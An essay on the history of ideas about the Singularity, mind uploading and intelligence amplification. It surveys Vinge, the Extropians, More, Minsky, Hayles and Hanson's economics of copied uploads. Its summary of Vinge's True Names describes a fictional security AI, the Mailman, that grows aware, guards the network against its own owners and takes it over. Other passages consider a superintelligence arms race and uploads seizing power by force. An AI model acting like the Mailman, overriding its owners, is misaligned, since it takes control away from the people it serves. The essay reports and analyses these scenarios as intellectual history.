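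In a 1996 essay for a British science-fiction convention, Vinge later described a kind of competition that does not have to be violent. He pointed out that bacteria compete constantly but also pass genes between very different types, so that losers as well as winners contribute to later solutions. Business corporations compete in a similar way, since few people die when a company fails and what its staff learned can be useful elsewhere. He imagined superhuman minds on a worldwide network competing like this, with the losers still taking part. This would require the boundaries between selves to be low and constantly shifting. People who hoped to go on existing as themselves would find this only partly comforting, and Vinge acknowledged that such a world would still be frightening.

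### Humans as their own successors

Near the end of the 1993 essay, Vinge asked what people would want if they could have the Singularity as they wished. He answered that humans would become their own successors, so that knowledge of their roots would temper any injustice. Those who stayed as they were would be treated kindly, and perhaps even given the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves. People could live as long as they could make the universe last.

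This comes closer than anything else in the essay to arguing that human origin makes successors safer, since a being that remembers having been human might go easier on the humans who remain. But Vinge was describing his most extravagant hopes, not making a forecast, and he immediately raised a difficulty. A mind that never grows cannot live forever, because within a few thousand years it would only repeat itself, so an immortal mind has to keep growing. When it has become great enough and looks back, he asked, "what fellow-feeling can it have with the soul that it was originally?"

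Vinge asked this about a single mind and its own past, and treated it as a problem about immortality, but it also weakens the hope he had just described. If the grown mind may feel nothing for the person it used to be, we have even less reason to expect it to care about neighbours who chose not to change. Moravec reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. He described uploads that bought so many improvements from AIs that they became AIs.

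Vinge did not conclude that the outcome would be bad. He thought that ideas of good and evil assume isolated, unchanging minds with limited communication between them, and would not fit beings that could copy and merge pieces of themselves. He saw the beginnings of a suitable ethics in a rule he remembered from I. J. Good, that people should treat their inferiors as they would like their superiors to treat them. Most of his friends did not believe in the rule, and he found it hard to say what a superior being would gain by following it. The rule would apply equally to an engineered AI and a former human.

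### A slow transfer in *True Names*

Vinge had already imagined one person becoming her own successor in *True Names*, a novella he wrote in 1979 and 1980 and published in 1981. Its main characters are Roger Pollack and a woman he knows only as Erythrina, who enter a worldwide computer network through equipment that reads their brain activity. They defeat the Mailman, a figure who is taking over the network and converses only by teleprinter, with long delays. They suppose the delays mean that the Mailman's operator is off the planet. Months later, signs of similar activity appear. Pollack suspects that Erythrina has taken the Mailman's place and goes to her apartment with a gun.

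Pollack finds a frail old woman named Debby Charteris, who has had one stroke and expects more. On the network, a program she wrote keeps a backup of the last thirty seconds of her thoughts. When her attention wanders, the program forces it back and reloads her short-term memory. If the lapse is serious, the program takes her place for several seconds, and she thinks Pollack may have mistaken this for a poor connection.

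She has worked out what the Mailman was. About ten years earlier, a National Security Agency team had tried to automate the protection of computer systems by writing a small kernel that would gradually grow more powerful and aware inside a large system. Managers cancelled the project, but somebody left a copy behind. It grew until it could hold a conversation, though it needed hours of processing for a few seconds of self-awareness, which explains the delays. It meant no harm by its own standards, because it was protecting the system from everyone, including the system's owners, as its programmers had intended.

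Charteris has adapted the kernel to accept a human personality. Each time she visits the network, she transfers a little more of herself into it, and when her body dies she expects to live on there, thinking very slowly until she can design faster processors.

This is gradual, like Moravec's operation, but nobody scans a brain or replaces any neurons. The successor runs on the kernel of an engineered AI, and Vinge did not explain how a personality gets into it. In an afterword to the story, Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, asked whether such beings would be genuine extensions of the people they came from, or merely new "artificial, person-things" that resembled them through some coincidence of structure.

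Charteris tells Pollack that he could probably still stop her, but he decides not to. He reflects that every race must pass through a few years or decades in which the goodwill of one or two individuals determines whether it will be enslaved or become great. That individual could have been the Mailman, and Pollack thanks God that it was Charteris. Vinge never states a preference for a human-based mind over an engineered one so plainly in his essays. But Pollack is fond of Charteris, and his evidence for trusting her is that she could have killed him and did not. On the way to her door, he had pictured a different kind of hacker in the Mailman's role, a recluse who disliked reality and would sit like a spider with all humanity in its web. The story gives reason to trust Charteris, but little reason to trust people in general. Vinge took a much darker view of copied minds in "The Cookie Monster"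 (2003).

### The 1998 discussion

Hanson explained in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that conversations about the Singularity ranged too widely for anyone to examine it properly. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, and 13 did. Vinge replied to them, and for two weeks in September 1998 anybody could join the discussion on the Extropians list. Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013) reprinted the comments of eight contributors in *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept*.

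Several contributors objected to Vinge's claim that nobody could know anything about the world after the Singularity. Bostrom observed that, if so, nobody would have any reason to try to bring it about in a desirable way, because nobody could foresee the results of their actions. This was a serious problem for Vinge, who wanted people to choose good initial conditions. Hanson argued that any mind with human-level understanding could grasp a higher one at least in general terms, though perhaps slowly. He asked Vinge to rebuke fans who used "unknowable" to shut down analysis.

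Vinge retreated to the milder claim that progress in a superhuman world would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past progress. His intuition still favoured the stronger claim, but he had come to take seriously a more moderate picture of a superhuman mind. Its self-aware part might be no deeper than a human, while enormous unconscious processing gave it extraordinarily good intuition. He also agreed that speculating about such minds was worthwhile, and thought that doing so would be a matter of life and death if the transition was slow.

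In *Singularity*, another message to the list, Hanson (1998) questioned Vinge's timing. Most thoughtful people, he wrote, would accept that superhuman AIs might transform the world over the next billion years. Vinge was suggesting that they would appear within a few decades and might transform the world within a few years after that. As far as Hanson could tell, the argument was that progress speeds up when the processors behind it speed up. Hanson replied that progress had accelerated enormously over the past hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become vastly faster over the past century without speeding up progress much.

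Hal Finney, another member of the list, replied that the world might not yet have had enough computing power to show an effect. That is a fair answer to Hanson's second point, but it gives no positive support for Vinge's short timetable. Hanson eventually gave up and concluded that Vinge had strong opinions about speed but was unwilling to elaborate on or defend them.

Max More doubted that human-level AI would lead quickly to superintelligence, or that superintelligence would transform the world in days or weeks. In response, Vinge described how the whole forecast could fail. He suggested that the effectiveness of software might rise only with the logarithm of hardware power, so that each doubling of computer power would add the same small amount. In that case, large software projects would keep collapsing, and analysts in 2050 would explain why machine intelligence had obviously been impossible.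 He still expected the transition to be very fast if it came, but added that a slow one "would be ever so much safer, and I hope for one".

In these replies Vinge tied safety to the speed of the change, whichever kind of mind caused it. The worst case he described was a sudden breakthrough during an arms race between two countries, each believing that the first to achieve superhuman intelligence will win permanently. They spy on each other with better and better technology, and in the final hours they take very big risks. Vinge thought this might cause a real extinction. The danger comes from the rivalry, and would be much the same whether the countries were building AIs or enhancing their own officers.

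Slower development was a possible but uncertain advantage of IA. On the list, Vinge saw a high possibility that AI would arrive suddenly. He agreed that IA might develop slowly, but warned that it could become explosive once it happened, and that it might emerge without the public noticing, from research that had not seemed relevant. His ranking of the possibilities did not include uploading. He put a very sudden Singularity arising from networks of many small devices first, and no Singularity at all second. IA tied for third with "Metaman", the idea that human society and its machines form a kind of superorganism, which he expected to emerge gently.

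Yudkowsky made the most enthusiastic contribution, arguing that the Singularity would be good and was almost certain to happen. Vinge admitted that he wanted to agree, and distrusted his own reaction for that reason. He noted that many of the most successful ideologies have included the claim that something is both good and inevitable, though he added that the claim is sometimes true.

### Where he stood in 2005

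In a September talk, Vinge (2005) again listed the possible paths to the Singularity: AI, an Internet that comes alive, networks of small devices, and IA through either computer interfaces or biology. He still did not include uploading. He now called the Singularity the most likely non-catastrophic future he could foresee, but warned that it could also be catastrophic. He was hopeful about a transition that took years. He found it very difficult to be optimistic about one that took less than about a hundred hours with no obvious warning, which would be more like an earthquake than a social change.

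This gave him a better argument for IA than the one he had in 1993. He thought attempts to ban research would probably fail, but IA might let researchers keep up as events approached the point of runaway. It might not slow the transition, but it could leave room for some thought and control. Together with the Internet, it could also let very large numbers of people help deal with what was happening. He was relying on people's ability to understand and supervise events, and did not claim that their motives were better than a machine's.

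He then gave the case against, which he credited to his friend Mike Gannis. It closely resembles the passage about fang and talon. People carry millions of years of "bloody baggage" that may be suicidal in modern conditions, while machines designed from scratch could be much less destructive. Gannis said that if humans were going to turn themselves into gods, he would trust only himself to go first.

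Vinge accepted the objection and said that any analysis of IA should take account of it. He suggested two ways to reduce the danger. Governments and others should strongly encourage public research, since nobody could ban secret military work on IA. As many people as possible should also benefit from IA, because humanity as a whole was already wiser than any individual. Both measures would help prevent a sinister elite, but they would do less about the baggage, since the enhanced people would all still carry it. Vinge would have to hope that a large number of them would restrain one another.

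## What did the Extropians hope to gain from uploading?

The Extropians hoped that uploading would let them live indefinitely and redesign themselves. Vinge worried about the instincts that enhanced people would keep, but Max More expected people to edit theirs. The Extropians seldom cited protection from AI as a reason to upload, and More left it out of the group's statement of principles.

### A long-term way to conquer death

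In July 1996 More posted *The Extropian Principles* to the mailing list because many newer subscribers might never have read them. The five principles were boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order, by which he meant a preference for markets and voluntary cooperation over central control. He mentioned uploading once, under self-transformation, where he discussed "any plausible means of conquering death". He described freezing the dead as an interim measure and moving the personality into "superior embodiments" as a long-term possibility.

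In the meantime, Extropians could try smart drugs, meditation and faster ways of learning. Max More expected brains and computers to be linked soon. The Observer treated the movement partly as a lifestyle, with its own T-shirts, greetings and handshake, and joked that the first step in transforming yourself was to take an upbeat new name.

Max More softened his language about death between a 1992 version of the Extropian principles and the 2003 version, both of which are on Lifeboat Foundation's site. In 1992 he sought "an unlimited lifespan" and "infinite existence", but in 2003 he asked only for "an open-ended lifespan".

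Uploading had attractions besides long life. In *From Human to Posthuman*, More wrote that an uploaded mind might run a million times faster than a brain and should be far easier to modify. He thought evolution had built particular patterns of behaviour into human nerves, and he wanted posthumans to be able to choose their own moods, emotional responses and even sexual orientation. He saw the power to change human motives as a benefit, which would have worried anyone who trusted uploads because they would inherit those motives.

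He said little about dangerous machines. In the principles he listed artificial intelligence among the technologies that would speed up the transformation of human life, and he expected people eventually to merge with their intelligent technology. He favoured developing powerful technologies carefully, but did not connect this with uploading. He discussed safety most directly when defending people's right to judge for themselves, without state interference, how safe it was to experiment on their own bodies and minds. That position is reasonable for smart drugs, whose risks fall mainly on the person who takes them, but much less convincing for a mind that runs a million times faster than the minds around it.

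The group's magazine gives a similar impression, though an index of titles is weak evidence. Reboil lists four *Extropy* articles with uploading in the title (one by David Ross, one by Ralph Merkle and two by Hanson), but no title that warns of danger from AI. Readers did know that machines might outcompete them. Neural Archive's *Extropy n.2* shows that More's 1993 essay on technological self-transformation appeared in the same issue as Moravec's "Pigs in Cyberspace", which was about uploads struggling to earn a living among AIs. The safety argument appeared on the mailing list, where a subscriber called den Otter wanted to upload before anyone built a superhuman AI. More discussed the dangers of technology in his later reply to Bill Joy.

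### Minsky's mind-children

Marvin Minsky brought a similar programme to a far larger audience in his *Scientific American* article *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994), which began with the limits of medicine. Average lifespans had risen from about 22 years in ancient Rome to about 75, but the maximum had stayed near 115. He thought curing individual diseases would not be enough, because every cell makes random chemical mistakes and the body has no master plan to repair itself from. Many computers keep spare copies of their most important programs and check them regularly, but no animal has evolved anything like this.

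Minsky proposed replacing the body's parts as they failed. A brain transplant would not work, because the patient would lose the knowledge that made them who they were. Engineers would instead have to copy the brain's parts, but only well enough to reproduce each part's important effects on the others. A million construction machines that each made a thousand parts a second would build a trillion parts in under 20 minutes, and he expected nanotechnology to provide such machines. Long before that, surgeons might attach new mental abilities through electrodes in the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerves that Moravec had also wanted to use.

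Minsky acknowledged that people who replaced their brains would be making themselves into machines, but he did not think it made sense to talk of "us" and "them". He borrowed Moravec's term "mind-children" and said that robots would inherit the Earth as our children. He used the term for future intelligent machines in general and did not separate people who had replaced their brains from minds that engineers had designed, so he could not ask which would be safer. His one warning was that people should take care with anything that can reproduce itself, including people.

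When Minsky presented these ideas to several audiences, at least three quarters of the listeners seemed to feel that human lives were already too long. People asked whether they would get bored or outlive their friends. His scientist friends had no such doubts, because they had more problems to solve than time to solve them. The general reaction worried him, and he wondered whether people so resigned to death might be dangerous because they had little to lose. His polls were informal, but they suggest that the Extropians were unusual in treating death as the most urgent problem of their time.

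### Changing without being replaced

Wanting to live forever may conflict with wanting to change without limit, because enough change may amount to dying. Moravec accepted that an upload's individuality would wear away. In his 1995 doctoral dissertation, Max More defended the view that a person could change enormously and survive. More (2014) later put the dissertation online as *The Diachronic Self*.

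More started from the philosopher Derek Parfit's view that a person's survival consists in psychological connections over time, such as memories, intentions and lasting dispositions. In *The Diachronic Self, Chapter 1* (2014), More measured connectedness by how much of the earlier person remains in the later one, so growth alone does not count against survival. Someone who lives for centuries and keeps half of their present characteristics would still be 50 per cent connected to their present self, even if they added so many new characteristics that the old ones became a tiny fraction of the total.

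In *The Diachronic Self, chapter 4* (2014), More tested the idea on a thought experiment by the philosopher Raymond Martin. A painless operation makes you stronger, kinder and more intelligent, but the more it improves you, the more of your memories you lose. Martin expected most people to accept the operation even if so much change meant they would cease to exist, and concluded that they care more about becoming who they want to be than about surviving. More agreed that many would accept, but denied that most of them would cease to exist. He thought memories matter less to identity than values, which shape a person's projects, skills and desires. Since nobody's ideal self would reject the values that make it ideal, he concluded that most people would keep the core of themselves.

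This picture is more hopeful than Moravec's, and it gives some reason to expect uploads to keep their human values while they change everything else. But part of it is true only by definition, because More held that a value you would give up was never really yours. He also admitted that a sudden, drastic improvement could end a person as surely as a massive stroke. Gradual change is risky too, because a person might approve of each edit when making it and still become someone their original self would find appalling. More also assumed that people would choose their changes freely, but some members of the mailing list doubted that they could.

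### Moving a person or copying one

Merkle made the case for uploading in a 1993 *Extropy* article that More and Vita-More (2013) reprinted in *The Transhumanist Reader*. He argued that a computer can model the brain because the brain is a material object, the laws of physics describe its behaviour, and a computer can model those laws. The only known ways to get a detailed enough description would destroy the brain, and the courts would object, so Merkle suggested waiting until the patient was legally dead. He compared death to switching off a computer, which loses the contents of its temporary memory but keeps what is in permanent storage. More's dissertation supports this approach, because he rejected definitions of death based on the heart or on consciousness and proposed one based on information.

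Merkle also conceded that a computer model would eventually behave differently from the original brain, just as a weather forecast fails after a week or two. He doubted that this mattered, because temperature changes, cosmic rays and last night's dinner already affect what a brain does next, and the model's errors might be smaller than those effects. This is a good answer to the fear that an upload would act out of character, but it doesn't address the fear that an upload would be somebody else, even if it behaved exactly like the original. Merkle imagined a scientist asking an upload whether it was really itself. The upload replied that it was, but any accurate copy would say the same.

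Ross preferred gradual replacement. His 1992 article describes tiny machines that enter the bloodstream and replace each neuron with an artificial equivalent while the patient stays awake. He thought people who had to lose consciousness first could not be sure beforehand that they would survive. But staying awake is as weak a test of survival as the button in Moravec's operation.

In November 1996, members of the Extropians' mailing list argued about whether the speed of uploading mattered. John Clark asked them to imagine meeting two people, one of whom then uploads quickly and the other slowly, and asked whether anyone could tell afterwards which was which. The writer Damien Broderick agreed that nobody could, but replied that Clark was asking from an outside observer's point of view. Broderick wanted to know whether someone would agree to die so that an exact copy could exist elsewhere,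 and he didn't think this question made him an enemy of uploading.

Another subscriber compared minds to Microsoft Word. If you open the program twice, you have two identical programs in memory, but they are not the same one, and a self-aware program could tell itself from its twin. David Musick (1996) also compared minds to software but found less cause for concern. He argued that if consciousness is a program, it repeatedly turns one very long number into another, and the length of the gaps between steps does not matter. By that reasoning, a pause between the scan and the first run of the copy would not matter either.

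Both sides accepted that a mind could run as software, but they disagreed about whether a person is the program or one particular run of it. Those who thought a person was one particular run therefore had reason to accept only gradual replacement.

More's dissertation helps explain why the gradual method felt safer. He observed that people doubt survival more when its cause lies outside the body, regardless of how reliable that cause is. The cause is internal when artificial parts slowly replace brain tissue, since each state of the brain still leads to the next, but external in a machine like Moravec's matter transmitter.

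More did not think the difference mattered. He pointed out that good eyesight once required good natural eyes but now often depends on glasses or surgery, so it would be parochial to insist on the normal cause of anything. He even held that if enthusiasts in 2330 reconstructed Francis Bacon from the traces he left behind, their Bacon would be the original, much as if he had been in a coma for centuries. He did not count a duplicate that matched Bacon by chance, because the first Bacon would have played no part in producing it. A destructive scan easily meets this requirement. But More had assumed from the start that survival consists in psychological connections, which anyone who thinks it requires one continuous run would deny.

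The preference for gradual replacement lasted into the 2010s. Wiley and Koene (2015) described it as a common conclusion of debates about uploading and argued against it in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*.

### Would anyone enjoy it?

More had presented a million-fold increase in speed as an attraction of uploading. On 12 June 1997 Hal Finney told the list that the extra speed might make life worse. He wrote that thinking faster does not in itself improve anyone's life, but helps them compete with slower thinkers. If competition remained important, people would feel pressure to run their minds as fast as they could.

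To a mind that ran so fast, everything else would seem to slow down. A scientist would wait subjective centuries for an experiment to finish. Even computers would seem a million times slower, so the beautiful virtual worlds that people expected to inhabit might look like cartoons. Some people might be delighted to get centuries of thinking done in a day, but Finney pointed out that they would also wait centuries for a day's change in the physical world.

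Hanson replied the same day by comparing fast uploads to early farmers. By most accounts, farmers had worse food and harder work than the nomadic herders before them, but farming supported a much larger economy, and most people alive descend from those who took it up. He did not dispute that fast uploads might live worse, but argued that they could still become the majority, as he had in his 1994 article.

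Rick Knight asked whether history had to repeat itself, and answered "No thanks." He already found the flow of information exhausting. To cope with it, he wanted software assistants, better-organised information and physical improvements to the brain's processing, perhaps through nutrition, training or drugs. He granted that farming had eventually given people time to think, but said it had also brought hoarding and exploitation. He gave reasons why someone might refuse to join the race, but did not explain how a society could stop it.

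A few days later Hara Ra suggested that uploads could control their own speed, so they could suspend themselves until an experiment was finished, or send out copies to wait for thousands of projects and merge with them afterwards. This would deal with the boredom, but anyone who slept through the delays would still fall behind rivals who found a use for the time. Another subscriber hoped that life in a simulation would at least be free of physical restraints. Eugene Leitl replied that the hardware would still be in the physical world, where signals take time to travel.

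This exchange matters more to the wider question of safety than the official principles do. Finney expected the pressure to come from other fast minds, which could all be uploads, so having started out as a human would not protect anyone from it.

### Hayles and the missing body

The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles made a deeper objection in *How We Became Posthuman* (1999). Moravec's hopeful account of the robot surgeon struck her as a nightmare, and she asked how anyone could think that a mind would stay the same in a completely different medium. She traced the idea to the 1940s and 1950s, when the founders of information theory and cybernetics began to treat information as separate from whatever carries it. This was useful to engineers designing telephone systems, but Hayles argued that it had grown into a belief that the pattern is what matters and the body is incidental.

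Hayles did not object to people and machines becoming closely connected, but she wanted people to accept that human life is finite and not to fantasize about unlimited power and bodiless immortality. Max More would have rejected outright the idea that people should accept a finite life.

Her history explains why pattern identity appealed to engineers, but a belief with a doubtful origin can still be true. The point about the medium is harder to answer, because emotions involve the heart, breath and hormones as well as the brain, so a model of the brain alone might leave out much of what a person feels. Defenders of uploading could offer to simulate the body too, but they would then concede that it matters. Max More did take the body seriously, and ended his dissertation with its place in personal identity.

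### What More thinks now

Giulio Prisco, who met More through the mailing list in the late 1990s, recently interviewed him and summarised the discussion in *A conversation with Max More*. Prisco used to find the Extropians' timetables unrealistic, but the progress of AI has made him more optimistic, while More has become more cautious about the near future. More doubts that large language models will lead to superintelligence or soon solve ageing, and he thinks regulation and culture often slow the adoption of new technology.

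In his summary, Prisco mentions uploading only as an interest of his own. He hopes a future superintelligence might reconstruct people from the detailed digital records they leave behind. Max More talked about preserving the dead, which he had called an interim measure in 1996. He now calls it "Plan A" because biological breakthroughs might not arrive in time for his generation.

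## What did Hanson expect if uploads came before AI?

In a 1994 article for the Extropians' magazine, Hanson considered how uploading would affect wages, while most Extropians discussed what it would do for the person uploaded. He expected people to make so many copies of the first uploads that wages would fall towards the cost of running a copy. He thought human values would then start to evolve again, much faster than before. He still thought almost everyone could end up richer.

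The bioethicist James Hughes attacked the article ten years later in his book *Citizen Cyborg*, calling the future it described a "dismal, elitist utopia". When Hanson and Hughes debated it by e-mail in 2006, Hanson recalled first working on the idea over Christmas 1993, in his first year of graduate study in economics. He thought speculation about the future drew on plenty of physics and biology but little social science, so he applied simple economic theory to the scenario he considered most important.

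### The assumption about AI

Hanson's scenario depends on AI being so hard that computers as powerful as a brain exist well before anyone knows how to program them to think. He had formed this impression over nine years of AI research and acknowledged that many AI researchers disagreed. He expected uploads first because he thought they would be easier, and did not argue that they would be safer than engineered AI or that anyone should build them first for that reason.

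Hanson's economic argument also assumed that AI would be hard to build. As long as no machine can replace a human mind, human labour stays valuable and most people keep working, even if they are very rich by present standards. Someone who owned loyal human-level AIs would have little reason to work, like someone who owned a hundred slaves as skilled as themselves. In a world without such AIs, an upload would be the first machine able to do a person's whole job, and whoever paid for it could make a great deal of money.

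Hanson expected uploads to have ordinary human motives for as long as their makers understood too little about the brain to change much inside it. He thought the upload era would end when researchers built affordable human-level AI or learned to redesign and merge uploaded minds, and he said it was particularly hard to see beyond that point. Broderick (2004), in *Racing toward the spike*, questioned whether uploads would stay recognisable even that long, since people made of code might find it easier to rewrite themselves and link their minds together.

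Members of the Extropians list returned to the subject in July 2000. In *Corporate Uploads Take Over*, Hanson (2000) assumed that running an upload would become cheaper than hiring a person while human labour was still highly valued, and that this would happen well before most individuals could afford to upload themselves without destroying their brains. He concluded that companies would create most of the first uploads. As an example, he compared a human worker at $50,000 a year with an upload at $500, and said that no campaign for services from "real people" would stop the shift to uploads.

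Robert Bradbury, another subscriber, expected the first upload to need a roomful of hardware and run up a very large electricity bill. He thought it might take 10 to 15 years for the running cost to fall below what a person spends on food, and that AI might have taken the jobs by then. Hanson agreed that this was possible. In that case, nobody would need uploads as cheap labour, and his forecast about them would mostly no longer apply.

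### A worker seven millimetres tall

Hanson expected that the earliest uploads would probably go mad or attempt suicide if they had no connection to the world. The same would probably happen if the model of the brain got a detail wrong, such as how hormones regulate emotion. But he thought crude fingers and eyes would be enough for an upload to enjoy life and earn a living by, say, writing novels or doing mathematics. He referred readers to Charles Platt's novel *The Silicon Man* for a fictional account of taking a brain apart.

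Hanson expected better hardware to allow much stranger lives. He combined his figure of 10<sup>15</sup> instructions per second with the tiny mechanical computers Drexler had described, and calculated that a human-shaped body about 7 mm tall could carry its own brain in its head, move and think about 260 times faster than an ordinary person, and use about 16 watts. The body would be about 1/260 of a tall person's height, so its limbs would have 1/260 as far to travel and would complete each movement 260 times sooner.

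Such a person would glow like Tinkerbell in air, or might live underwater to keep cool. Hanson imagined that, with enough power and cooling, billions of them could live in one high-rise building, among tiny trees and houses, under an artificial sun that rose and set 260 times a day. A billion of these bodies would use 16 gigawatts, about as much as sixteen large nuclear reactors produce.

### How one lawyer could take over a profession

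The more important difference between an upload and a person is that an upload is easy to copy. Hanson imagined an uploaded contract lawyer who does not mind whether there are more people like her. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her job, spouse and possessions, while the copy would have all her skills but otherwise start from scratch. She might agree if she thought the copy's life would be worth living. If lawyers earn enough, the copy could even borrow the price of its brain and body and repay the loan from its wages.

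As an example with invented numbers, suppose that 10,000 contract lawyers each earn $100,000 a year, and that each additional 1,000 lawyers lowers the yearly wage by $2,000. A copy pays $8,000 a year on its loan. The uploaded lawyer thinks a copy's life is worth living if it has at least $12,000 a year left for electricity, repairs, rent and a few pleasures, so her copies will accept any wage of $20,000 or more.

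| Lawyers at work | Yearly wage | What a copy has left after its loan payments |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $100,000 | $92,000 |
| 25,000 | $70,000 | $62,000 |
| 40,000 | $40,000 | $32,000 |
| 50,000 | $20,000 | $12,000 |

Copying stops at 50,000 lawyers, because one more would push the wage too low. If the human lawyers can earn $40,000 in other work, they have all left by then, and every contract lawyer is a copy of the same woman.

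Their clients gain most. They save $80,000 a year on each of the 10,000 lawyers they already employed, or $800 million. They also hire 40,000 more, whose work is worth on average $40,000 more than it costs, which adds $1.6 billion. The displaced human lawyers lose $60,000 a year each, or $600 million in total, so the clients could compensate them in full and still be $1.8 billion better off. Lenders earn a return on their loans. The copies consider their lives only just worth living. The original lawyer's wage has fallen by four fifths, which leaves her worse off unless she invested in her copies.

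The first lawyer might want to stop making copies earlier to protect her wage. Hanson answered that a few willing uploads, as long as there are too many to conspire to keep wages high, are enough for competition to push pay down to the lowest wage any of them will accept. Suppose a second uploaded lawyer is just as skilled but is satisfied if her copies have $7,000 left after the same loan payments. Her copies will work for $15,000, which the first lawyer's copies will not. The profession ends up with 52,500 lawyers, all copies of the second woman.

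Hanson expected several things to slow the effect of uploads on real labour markets. People learn most of a job from colleagues, and most workplaces would still run at human speed when the first uploads arrived. Janitors would be safe for longer than programmers because their work needs a body. A large family of identical minds might lack variety in creative work, though it could build a good reputation in standardised work such as contract law. Some families might limit the number of copies centrally to keep their prices up. But if a well-paid trade had no trained upload, somebody would lend a copy the money to learn it.

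### Selection for people who can bear it

Hanson thought that copying would change human values as well as wages, because uploads who wanted less would outcompete the others. If children tend to inherit their parents' values, evolution should eventually favour whatever values produce the most descendants. This selection is slow among ordinary humans, and he thought the world was changing too fast for it to catch up. Uploads could multiply as fast as factories could build brains and bodies for them, and a copy would inherit its original's values far more reliably than a child inherits its parents'.

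At first, selection would favour capable people who would work for very little and who valued life even when it was hard. Lenders would speed this up by looking for people with the most extreme and pliable values, who would be the most likely to repay. Someone might try drugs or even torture on an upload, restarting it from the same saved state after each attempt. Hanson did not advocate this, and suspected that human values varied enough to make it unnecessary, but he thought that if it worked, someone would probably do it.

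In the long run, Hanson expected selection to favour whatever earned a lineage of uploads the most money to buy new copies. An upload that made copies just because it liked having them around would multiply for a while, then lose out to lineages that invested more carefully. Selection would eliminate spending on unprofitable "frills", but uploads would not become as poor as possible, because they would keep useful skills and any leisure that paid for itself.

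Hanson also expected attitudes to death to change. An upload might make a copy for a risky venture, knowing that the copy would probably run out of money and face eviction from its brain. Some people would regard that as dying. Others might think it no worse than forgetting a party because they were drunk, and Hanson expected evolution to make people with this view more common. Children would be a poor investment when anyone could copy a trained adult, and in 2006 he said there might be almost none.

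If Hanson was right, most uploads would sincerely say their lives were worth living. That would be weak evidence that the conditions were good, because anyone who found them unbearable would have refused to be copied.

### How nearly everyone could gain

Although wages would fall, Hanson expected total wealth to rise, because a much larger workforce would produce more. People who owned enough capital, such as land and shares in the firms that lent to uploads, would gain more from that capital than they lost in wages. They could stop working and still get richer, and if they uploaded without making copies, they could live almost forever. He therefore advised readers to invest in mutual funds and property, and to look for ways to sell part of their future wages. If politicians had to act, he thought they should tax uploads and compensate people who lost out, instead of banning anything.

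In 1997 Hal Finney worried that competition would force minds to run ever faster, and in July 2000 he made a similar point about copying. An upload might prefer a world where a thousand copies earn a million dollars each to one where a million copies earn a thousand dollars each. Yet each upload might agree to make one or two more copies, since somebody would pay for them, and together they would end up in the poorer world. Hanson had argued that highly copied uploads would not mind being poorer, because their choices showed that they preferred many poor copies to one rich one. Finney's example shows that uploads could make those choices while still preferring fewer, richer copies, so Hanson's conclusion does not follow.

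Hanson replied that a new competitor always hurts existing ones, but that in a competitive market the losses do not outweigh the gains to everyone else. He said there would always be some way to redistribute the gains that left every creature better off, including uploads. Two days later he acknowledged that such transfers are typically not arranged, but said people could protect themselves by owning a variety of assets. This would not protect a copy that starts life in debt, because it would have no assets to diversify.

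Hanson also thought extra lives were valuable in themselves. In Finney's example, both worlds earn a billion dollars, but one contains a thousand times as many people. In a 2006 discussion, Hughes asked Hanson whether he accepted philosophers' "repugnant conclusion", that a huge population whose lives are barely worth living can be better than a smaller and happier one. Hanson said it had never seemed repugnant to him. Someone who cares more about how well each person lives could agree with all of Hanson's economics and still consider the result a disaster.

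Hughes wanted governments to protect uploads with minimum wages, limits on working hours and controls on copying. Hanson answered with an example in which the hardware for an upload costs $1 a year and the minimum wage is $100 a year. An upload who needs 10,000 employees would have to pay them $1 million a year, but could secretly make 10,000 copies of himself for $10,000. To stop him, inspectors might have to check every computer that could run an upload efficiently, in every country. Both men agreed this would take global governance. Hanson's example shows that the law would be hard to enforce, but it doesn't show that governments shouldn't try.

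Hanson insisted that he had written a forecast, and said he began by assuming light regulation because economists usually start with the simplest case. He denied being a libertarian and mentioned the scenario's drawbacks. But he had also called it exciting and wanted it to happen sooner, so he was recommending uploading as well as predicting it.

### Why he did not want to wait

Finney expected voters to restrict uploads once they saw that their jobs were at risk. Hanson replied that voters' reaction would depend on how well they had diversified their assets, and asked how hard other countries would try to stop a country that was getting rich from uploads.

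Hanson also thought that delaying uploading would make the change less fair. If scanning a brain is expensive but copying an upload is cheap, the first few dozen people to upload could fill nearly every job with billions of copies before anyone else could afford to join them. Computers would keep getting cheaper even if politicians held back uploading, so a longer delay would let the first uploads copy themselves faster. More of the supporting technology would also be ready by then, so he expected a delayed change to be more sudden and dangerous.

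This is a reasonable argument against delaying uploading without doing anything else. But Hanson's claim that nearly everyone could gain depended on people owning varied assets and on laws that let lenders collect debts from uploads. A delay would give governments time to arrange both.

In a later mailing-list message titled *Robin Hanson*, Finney (2004) raised a different problem. Hanson had concluded in another essay that the world economy takes a long time to absorb even a very widely useful technology such as the computer, and Finney wondered how to reconcile this with Hanson's prediction about uploads. The 1994 article suggests a partial answer, because a copied lawyer would arrive fully trained, whereas companies had to reorganise their work around computers. But Hanson had also written that labour markets need time to absorb new workers.

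### Short people and tall people

Hanson considered whether uploads might refuse to repay their loans and take over by force. He compared this to short people killing all the tall people one night. Short people could do it if they coordinated, but they know that blond people might be killed next, and some of their best friends are tall. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations, or slaves and their masters. He therefore wanted uploads to live, work and trade among ordinary people, and warned against treating them as property, taxing them especially heavily or banishing them to space. Moravec later proposed sending ex-humans to space for everyone's safety.

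Hanson's forecast makes the comparison less reassuring. He thought most uploads might descend from a few dozen people, selected for unusual values. He expected most humans to have stopped working, so they would not meet uploads on the job. As uploads became more common, he expected whole communities of them to standardise on faster speeds. To an upload living 260 times faster than a human, a human friend's next-day reply would seem to take more than eight months, and many generations of copying could pass while a human parliament debated one bill.

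A million copies of one person might also find it easy to coordinate, while short people have no special way of doing so. Hanson expected the copies in some families to be very loyal to one another and those in others to fight constantly.

Hanson could reply that selection would favour uploads who protect their long-term finances. He suggested that lenders could refuse credit to any upload whose copies had deliberately defaulted, which would give all the copies a reason to keep their promises. This might work well while uploads needed human capital, but it would work less well once they owned enough to lend to one another. Humans would then be living on payments from people who no longer needed anything from them. Integration may still be the best policy available, but the comparison with short people does not show that the risk is small. Hanson also recommended integration for AIs, so he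 was not relying on uploads' human origin.

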